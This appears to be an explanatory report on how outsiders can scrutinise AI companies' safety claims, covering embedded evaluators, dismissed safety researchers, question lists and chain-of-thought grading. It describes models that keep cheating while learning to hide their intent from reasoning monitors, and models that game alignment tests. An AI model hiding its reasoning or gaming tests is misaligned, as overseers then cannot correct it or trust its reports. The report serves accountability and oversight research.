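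A METR employee ran a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. METR said in its March summary that the exercise covered only "a subset" of the company's monitoring and security systems. If this was the exercise that Anthropic overstated in its April risk report, anyone who had read METR's summary could have caught the mistake before Anthropic corrected it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a different arrangement, in which METR assessed several companies, none of which had the right to approve the industry-wide report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements but warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

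### The embedded evaluators

On September 12, Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access to its models, staff or records, and so can investigate questions as they arise instead of testing one finished model.

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16.

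| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic: SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chapter of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic: Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model capabilities, resistance to attack and whether models behave as intended | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
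| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months |
| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing results about models used only internally |
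| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the best terms of the seven at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. These terms look stricter for Anthropic than those for the acceleration study, but it isn't clear how much of the evidence missing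 from that study METR could have published under them.

Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic financially, but it seems to fail a stricter rule that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, under which embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company.

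Nonprofits can avoid some of this by raising their own money. METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. Most evaluators are much less financially secure. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said "the problem, as always, is money" in a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

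OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman pledged. A six-week visit with an agreed list of subjects gives the assessors less access than employees have. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can't see Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The access is still valuable because it includes OpenAI's alignment tests and records of its training runs, which outsiders normally can't see. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and says it wants to give Transluce broader access early in 2027.

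Apollo's terms on publication are unusually detailed. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but also gives it some control over the evidence that is hardest to get from documents, such as whether anyone objected to a decision.

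No embedded evaluator appears to have published a report under the new arrangements yet. METR's acceleration study does not seem to count, since McCandlish says that it began well before Amodei's pledge and is separate from it.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accuses them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The researchers say they were doing their jobs.

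Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over "the way I communicated with METR", but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor how its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

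Researchers monitor an agent's thinking partly by reading the text it produces as it reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so the company shared at least part of the researchers' concern. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep such monitoring possible. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

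OpenAI responded on October 9. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It did not describe the breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

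Both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, but he could still have shared something without authorisation. OpenAI could have found a real violation and punished it more harshly because the researchers were inconvenient. The public does not know what information the case concerns, who received it, which rule is at issue, or whether OpenAI has tolerated similar conduct by others. A spokesperson told CNBC that the violations involved "accessing" sensitive information as well as handling it, so the case may not be only about METR.

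In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was not clear what they had leaked either. OpenAI could show its evidence to an independent lawyer, who could say whether it supports the accusation without publishing the sensitive material.

The effect of the firings on other employees may matter more than who was right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand testimony from someone in a dispute with the company, but employees can become more cautious without knowing exactly why OpenAI fired their colleagues. An evaluator who interviews them will then probably learn less.

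### How to weigh what employees say

Some employees speak under their own names. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. He wrote in an essay, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His job gave him direct knowledge of what OpenAI tested and published, and readers can check that he held the job. His judgement of the industry's culture is an opinion, and he had less direct knowledge of other companies.

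Anonymous sources are harder to assess. In November, more than two dozen people told Axios about doubts over future models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills reports that some think controlling these models is a fixable technical problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. That disagreement makes a coordinated campaign less likely, and the number of sources makes it hard to blame the story on one disgruntled employee.

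The 24 sources in the Axios report don't show what share of the staff is worried, because people with concerns may be more willing to talk to a reporter. They also don't prove that the models can't be released safely. Several people in the same meeting may repeat one colleague's opinion, so 24 sources can amount to much less than 24 separate pieces of evidence. The report is good evidence of a serious debate inside the companies, but weaker evidence about which side is right.

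Anonymous testimony is more useful when it describes an event the source saw. "My manager cancelled the test on Tuesday" is better evidence than "nobody here takes testing seriously", even from the same person. The people who told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had refused requests for computing power were describing decisions that probably left records. A careful reporter will say how the source knows, whether anyone else independently confirmed the claim, and how the company responded to it. Readers should also consider the source's motives, since a former employee may resent the company and a current one may own shares whose value depends on its reputation.

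### Terms that make inside access informative

An outside reviewer should be able to choose its questions and follow up on what it finds. If the company chooses the questions, the reviewer can study a minor risk thoroughly and never look at the major one. METR has asked companies to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about limits on access. It would also help if every review listed the requests the company refused.

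Reviewers need time because early impressions can be wrong. METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further and found no significant ones, but it changed its mind about them several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer who left after the first week might have published a different conclusion with equal confidence.

If the evidence stays secret, readers have to trust a reviewer's judgement, even when the reviewer has plenty of time and no financial ties. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a strong case for disclosing the evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game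 them. If the methods were reliable, an auditor could just report that a company passed, but other researchers need the evidence to find out whether the methods work at all.

Companies reasonably worry about handing over secrets, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. But companies could let more than one outside organisation see the evidence and still keep it from competitors. A second group of reviewers could examine the unredacted report under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agrees. Congress could also subpoena the full report on Anthropic, as thezvi recommends, and have its own experts read it in private.

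## Questions to put to an AI company and how to judge the answers

The seven cases in the table differ in who asked, what they could compel, and what evidence anyone had for checking the answer.

| Case | Who asked | Power over the companies | How specific the question was | What came back | What others checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Researchers scoring 16 signatories | None | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Nothing new; the researchers used published documents | The wording of the commitments |
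| Letters to OpenAI and Google | US senators and British parliamentarians | None from a letter alone | Mostly specific, though the senators misquoted OpenAI's pledge | A letter without amounts, and a general assurance through a journalist | Former staff and anonymous sources for OpenAI; public dates for Google |
| Seoul safety frameworks | Governments, then researchers who graded the results | None | Specific about contents, open about where to set thresholds | 12 frameworks | 65 criteria and earlier versions of the same documents |
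| Covert chatbot tests | The GAO | None needed, since anyone can use the products | Very specific: will the chatbot help plan an attack? | Plans from all four chatbots, then written objections | Experts, research and site visits |
| SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | California and the European Commission | Fines and, in the EU, binding demands for information | A list of required subjects, plus detailed EU requests | Public frameworks and system cards; private replies to the EU | In California, a watchdog group compared OpenAI's conduct with its frameworks |
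| Hugging Face break-in | State attorneys general, a senator and two nonprofits | Subpoenas and a lawsuit for the states; agreed access for the nonprofits | Specific about events and records | A dated timeline and a redacted outside review | About 1,300 transcripts and Hugging Face's own findings |
| Anthropic's research pace | METR | None, but Anthropic agreed to give access | One quantity: how much faster is research going? | An estimate with most of the best evidence removed | Internal data and about 15 interviews |

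### What the informative answers had in common

The most useful answers gave dates or quantities for a particular model or event. OpenAI's timeline of the break-in gives the day of each alert, so readers can see how long its staff took to act. OpenAI gave no amount in its letter to the senators about computing power.

A company is also less likely to leave out a fact that someone outside it can supply. Hugging Face had records of the attack, the GAO had the chatbots' answers, and anyone could look up when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

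Legal power over companies made less difference to what the public learned than one might expect. The GAO could not order the four companies to do anything, yet it produced one of the clearest findings. The European Commission can demand answers, but the public may never read them.

### Twelve questions to send

Anyone could send the questions below after filling in the model, document or date. The evasive answers are invented, but each resembles replies companies have given.

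| Subject | Question | A full answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 1. Which tests did Model X have to pass before your staff could use it for ordinary work? | Names the tests and gives the dates when they ended and when staff use began | "We test our models rigorously at every stage." |
| Internal deployment | 2. What share of your models' internal sessions does your monitoring review, and how soon? | Gives a percentage and a delay, and lists what the monitoring leaves out | "Our monitoring covers all standard uses." |
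| Thresholds | 3. What result would have led you to conclude that Model X had crossed a threshold? | Gives a result the company chose before testing, and the actual result | "Model X did not reach our threshold." |
| Stopping a release | 4. Who can stop a release or a training run, and who can overrule them? | Gives job titles and the last time someone used the power | "Appropriate bodies oversee these decisions." |
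| Evaluations | 5. Which version of Model X did you test, with which safeguards on, and what changed before release? | Identifies the version and lists every later change | "Any changes were minor." |
| Evaluations | 6. Had Model X trained on any of the test material, and did it show signs of knowing it was being tested? | Says how the company checked and how often it found either problem | "We take steps to keep our tests reliable." |
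| Security | 7. Roughly how many people can copy the full model weights, and who last tested your defences? | Gives a rough number, the name of an outside firm and a date | "We use industry-leading security." |
| External access | 8. Which outsiders examined Model X, for how long, and what did you refuse to show them? | Names them, lists the refusals and explains who controlled publication | "We worked with more than 100 experts." |
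| Incidents | 9. How many times since a given date has a model got past its permitted limits? | Defines an incident, then gives the date, the effect and the time to detection for each | "We have already published a report on this." |
| Incidents | 10. Whom do you have to notify after a serious incident, and how quickly? | Cites a written policy with a deadline | "We work closely with the authorities." |
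| Staff and computing | 11. What share of your computing power went to safety research last quarter, and how many people work on it full time? | Gives both figures and says what counts as safety research | "Safety is a growing priority." |
| Past commitments | 12. On this date you promised the following, in these words. Is the promise still in force? | Says yes or no; if no, gives the date and the reason | "Our approach has evolved." |

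Companies have become somewhat more specific about internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by employees, and that the company monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". The second claim is easier to prove false than the company's earlier claim about "standard" deployments, because people are less likely to argue about whether a model used a tool. Someone who sends the first question could now ask what the review has to contain.

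Legal documents may cover less internal use than readers assume. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says its risk assessment process applies to released models, and only "in some cases" to models the company uses internally. Readers can ask OpenAI which cases those are.

The third and fourth questions belong together, because a threshold is of little use if nobody has to act on it. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described how a company would first choose the threshold, then commit to particular safeguards and be ready to pause if they are missing. But companies have been less clear about who would order the pause. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who found that published frameworks include a power to pause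 or restrict a model but don't name the person or team who holds it. Companies may well have assigned the job internally, and if so, they could easily give the job title.

A list of committees can also be an evasive answer. *All the labs AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes an older Google DeepMind framework that named three councils joined by "and/or", so a reader could not tell which had to approve a plan. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions. Asking whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the decision on Model X would avoid both problems.

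Companies can usually answer the fifth question for several points in time. The frameworks that METR compared in March 2025 typically provided for tests during training, before release and afterwards. The sixth question matters because even careful companies make mistakes about training data. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had said that the model trained only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The model had also trained on public test puzzles. The error did not invalidate the reported scores, because they came from a separate set that the model had not trained on.

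A company's list of external testers is much less informative than the terms they worked under. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring last summer and wrote a 61-page report for the company, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact it, and they could not independently disclose the redactions.

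Fixed answer choices can make a question harder to evade. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), companies could answer that they had no written policy on notifying outside bodies, that they had to tell a regulator, or that they also had to inform the public. More than one company chose "No policy", an admission that a press office would be unlikely to volunteer. The survey also offered "Other", which companies need when none of the listed answers fits but can also use to avoid the question.

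The ninth question is what the company's systems do when they detect a problem. OpenAI has recommended alerts that reach an on-call employee and automatically pause the affected training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. An asker could ask whether OpenAI has such alerts for every large run, and how many times it has paused one.

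The twelfth question works only if it quotes the company exactly. By shortening OpenAI's computing pledge, the senators made it easier for the company to answer a slightly different question. It also helps to ask which document the company considers binding. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework, it said its older Preparedness Framework included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI may therefore consider a promise voluntary if it appears only in the older document.

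### A procedure for judging an answer

1. Identify the kind of statement. The verb usually shows whether the company is making a promise, describing a procedure, reporting a result, or giving an opinion or plan. "We will", "we do" and "we found" are different claims, and "developers should" does not commit anyone to anything.

2. Fix the model, the date and the quantity. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which could mean almost anything. It then gave a more precise description: a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The opening of Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) shortened this to a pause in "reinforcement learning training", which sounds much broader. If the company's original wording is available, use that.

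3. Ask what would show the statement to be false, and who has that evidence. One training log could disprove OpenAI's claim about the pause, if it showed reinforcement learning on one of those models during the two weeks. OpenAI holds the logs, so for now the claim is checkable only in principle.

4. Look for outside evidence, and make sure the outsider checked the relevant point. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. The patches are therefore still only OpenAI's claim, even though it appears in news about an independent review.

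5. Compare earlier versions. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic changed one word in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The card had described a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic restored the original wording, "all future frontier models". The change was a legitimate correction. But someone who had read only the first version would have expected the commitment to cover more models.

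6. Record what the company did not answer. Put its reply next to the original question, mark each part as answered, partly answered or avoided, and send one follow-up about the gaps. If the company gives a reason for not answering, record that as well.

The judgement then depends on how the reader treats gaps in the answer. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes three options: assume that the missing facts support the company, rely only on the evidence the company provided, or assume that the company selected its evidence to persuade. It helps to try all three, because a conclusion that holds only under the first depends on trusting the company, while one that holds even under the third requires hardly any trust.

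### What a good report of a test contains

Many answers about safety rely on test scores, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the company got it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard of 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

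| Group | What the company should report | What readers can judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test concerns, an example question and answer, and any score that would confirm or rule out concern | Whether the test has much to do with the danger |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the company checked their quality, who or what marked them, and how reliable the marking was | Whether the score means anything |
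| Getting the model to perform | The exact version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to bring out its abilities | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt |
| The model's results | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Whether the score could be luck |
| Comparison | How people performed, who they were and how the company recruited them, or another comparison if human results are not suitable | Whether the score is high |
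| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, predictions for future models, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements | Whether the company could reasonably have concluded something else |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, a test marked only by people does not need a description of automatic marking. If a test has only one kind of marker, 22 or 23 of the 28 criteria apply, depending on whether the company also tested people.

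The requirement to report safeguards is especially important because a company can test a model that already refuses dangerous requests, get a low score and present it as evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Someone who later gets past the refusals may find that the model has a lot of that knowledge. Changes to a familiar test also matter because they can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a set of laboratory questions that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open answers for its o3 model. The change probably improved the test, but readers could no longer directly compare the score with earlier ones.

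McCaslin and colleagues note that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself, so a company could meet every criterion by fully describing a useless test. The current version also covers only benchmarks with a fixed set of questions in chemistry and biology, though they think extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. They also mention a related proposal, Audit Cards, for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, such as what data and computing power the evaluators had.

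A sensible way for a company to handle dangerous details is to leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. An asker can suggest this arrangement if a company says that a full answer would help attackers.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three reports came out before STREAM, so any gaps show what was normal at the time and can't fairly be treated as a refusal to follow it. Companies that publish reports now have less excuse for gaps.

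A reader with no scientific training can use the last group of criteria. They can ask the company how many days staff had between the final results and the release, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. Both questions have short answers that wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

### Anthropic on the pace of its research

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. In July, it had written that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

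The finding looks like a measurement, but it is partly an opinion, because no single test settles whether a model has crossed this threshold.

A system card is about one model, while the pace of Anthropic's research depends on every model its staff use, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's models together could have doubled the pace even if Opus 5.5 alone has not. Readers also need to know what counts as the normal pace and how many months an increase must last to be "sustained". Otherwise, a company could observe a doubling for a whole quarter and call it temporary.

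The finding would be false if progress ran at double the normal pace for the agreed period and AI caused the speedup. METR's study of Anthropic provides outside evidence on both points. The pace was about twice the earlier one, and METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

If the normal pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8, just short of doubling it. AI alone would have doubled the pace if the overall pace were 2.25, because 80% of the extra 1.25 is 1. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace of 3, in which case AI alone would have raised it to 2.6.

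By this calculation, METR's best estimate supports Anthropic, but its range includes figures that do not. The policy can also be read less favourably to the company. It requires the pace to double, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, so an overall pace of 2 might be enough, which would put Anthropic at the threshold.

A comparison with OpenAI helps less. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's claim is about the tasks a model can do, so it cannot be compared with a claim about how fast a whole company is improving its models.

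The finding looks weaker when you compare earlier versions. Anthropic revised the definition of the threshold in April and again in July, so its conclusions from different months may be answers to different questions. Its public report in August also left out a doubt that was in the private version.

The finding was probably true as worded in September. But "no doubling" is true at both 1.1 and 1.99, which would call for very different levels of concern. Anthropic could fix this by publishing its best estimate and range each time, and saying whether these figures include models that only its staff can use.

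### OpenAI on what its graders can see

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader, often another AI model, scores each attempt. If the grader lowers the score because the written reasoning contains a plan to cheat, the model may keep cheating but learn not to write the plan down. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and made models hide their intent.

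It would be reassuring to hear from OpenAI that its graders do not see the reasoning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, recommends that they "should not be able to see" it, according to The Indian Express, but a recommendation does not confirm that this is OpenAI's current practice. OpenAI calls the document "initial guidelines" for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough, and says it is working towards such cases.

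The first step of the procedure already changes the result, because a recommendation does not become false if OpenAI fails to follow it. Getting a checkable claim would require asking OpenAI in which training runs since September 28 a grader had access to a model's reasoning, and in what share of attempts.

It would be false for OpenAI to claim that its graders have never seen a model's reasoning during training. Redwood Research's review discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found this after it built a system that detects the mistake automatically and used it to scan earlier training runs.

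OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' results on a test of how well monitors can understand them stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that test, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had.

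The remaining concern is about effects too small for these checks to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases. That would be 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review's figure is ten times as high, apparently a slip.) Training on a very large scale might still teach the model to stop mentioning such wishes without changing the rest of its reasoning or its test results. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the mistake had suppressed concerning statements of some kind.

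Readers cannot calculate how likely this is because OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning it does, which is commercially sensitive. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they thought the grader was unlikely to have behaved this way, but could not share their reasons. OpenAI's case looks very reasonable under the most trusting of the three assumptions, but the reviewer found it "absolutely not convincing" under the most suspicious.

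Outsiders can check some of the consequences. OpenAI has released many of its tests of how well monitors can understand a model's reasoning, so other developers can use them, though some rely on private data. A good result on these tests would not show what the graders saw. METR is better placed to find out because it is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it would need permission to see what the graders received.

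The guideline is still stricter than OpenAI's March 2025 advice, which was only to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning. A grader that was shown the reasoning but mostly ignored it might have satisfied that advice, but would violate the guideline. Even perfect compliance would leave other problems. Redwood Research points out that models also learn from the outputs of earlier models, and that rewarding a model's final answers can change how it reasons.

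The evidence supports saying that OpenAI recommends hiding reasoning from graders, has failed to do so in the past, and has a system for detecting such failures, but not that its graders never see the reasoning.

### Mistakes that askers make

Silence is weak evidence of bad conduct, because a careful company may stay silent for legal or security reasons. Before reporting that a company refused to answer, whoever asked should check that the question reached the right person and that the answer isn't already in a system card. Silence is stronger evidence if the company had promised to publish the information, or if its competitors have published it without obvious harm.

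Readers can also mistake a long answer for a good one. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi compared Anthropic's 150-page system card for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He much preferred the system card, but complained that in several places both companies described a test but withheld the results. The number of STREAM criteria a report meets is a better measure of its quality than its length.

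The most harmful mistake may be to punish a company for admitting problems. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that a model in limited internal use had failed in ways its tests had not anticipated. The company had paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A company that never looked for such failures would have had nothing to disclose, so it would look safer to anyone who simply counts admissions.

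Scorers can reward candour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked OpenAI second, partly because the company regularly disclosed malicious uses of its products and was the only one to have published its whistleblowing policy.

Candour about a mistake does not excuse it, though, and it is best to judge the two separately. Anthropic also accidentally let graders see its models' reasoning in about 8% of training attempts for Claude Mythos and two other models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases at the company, one of which involved a miscommunication about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the mistakes, but repeating much the same mistake is still evidence that its procedures were inadequate.
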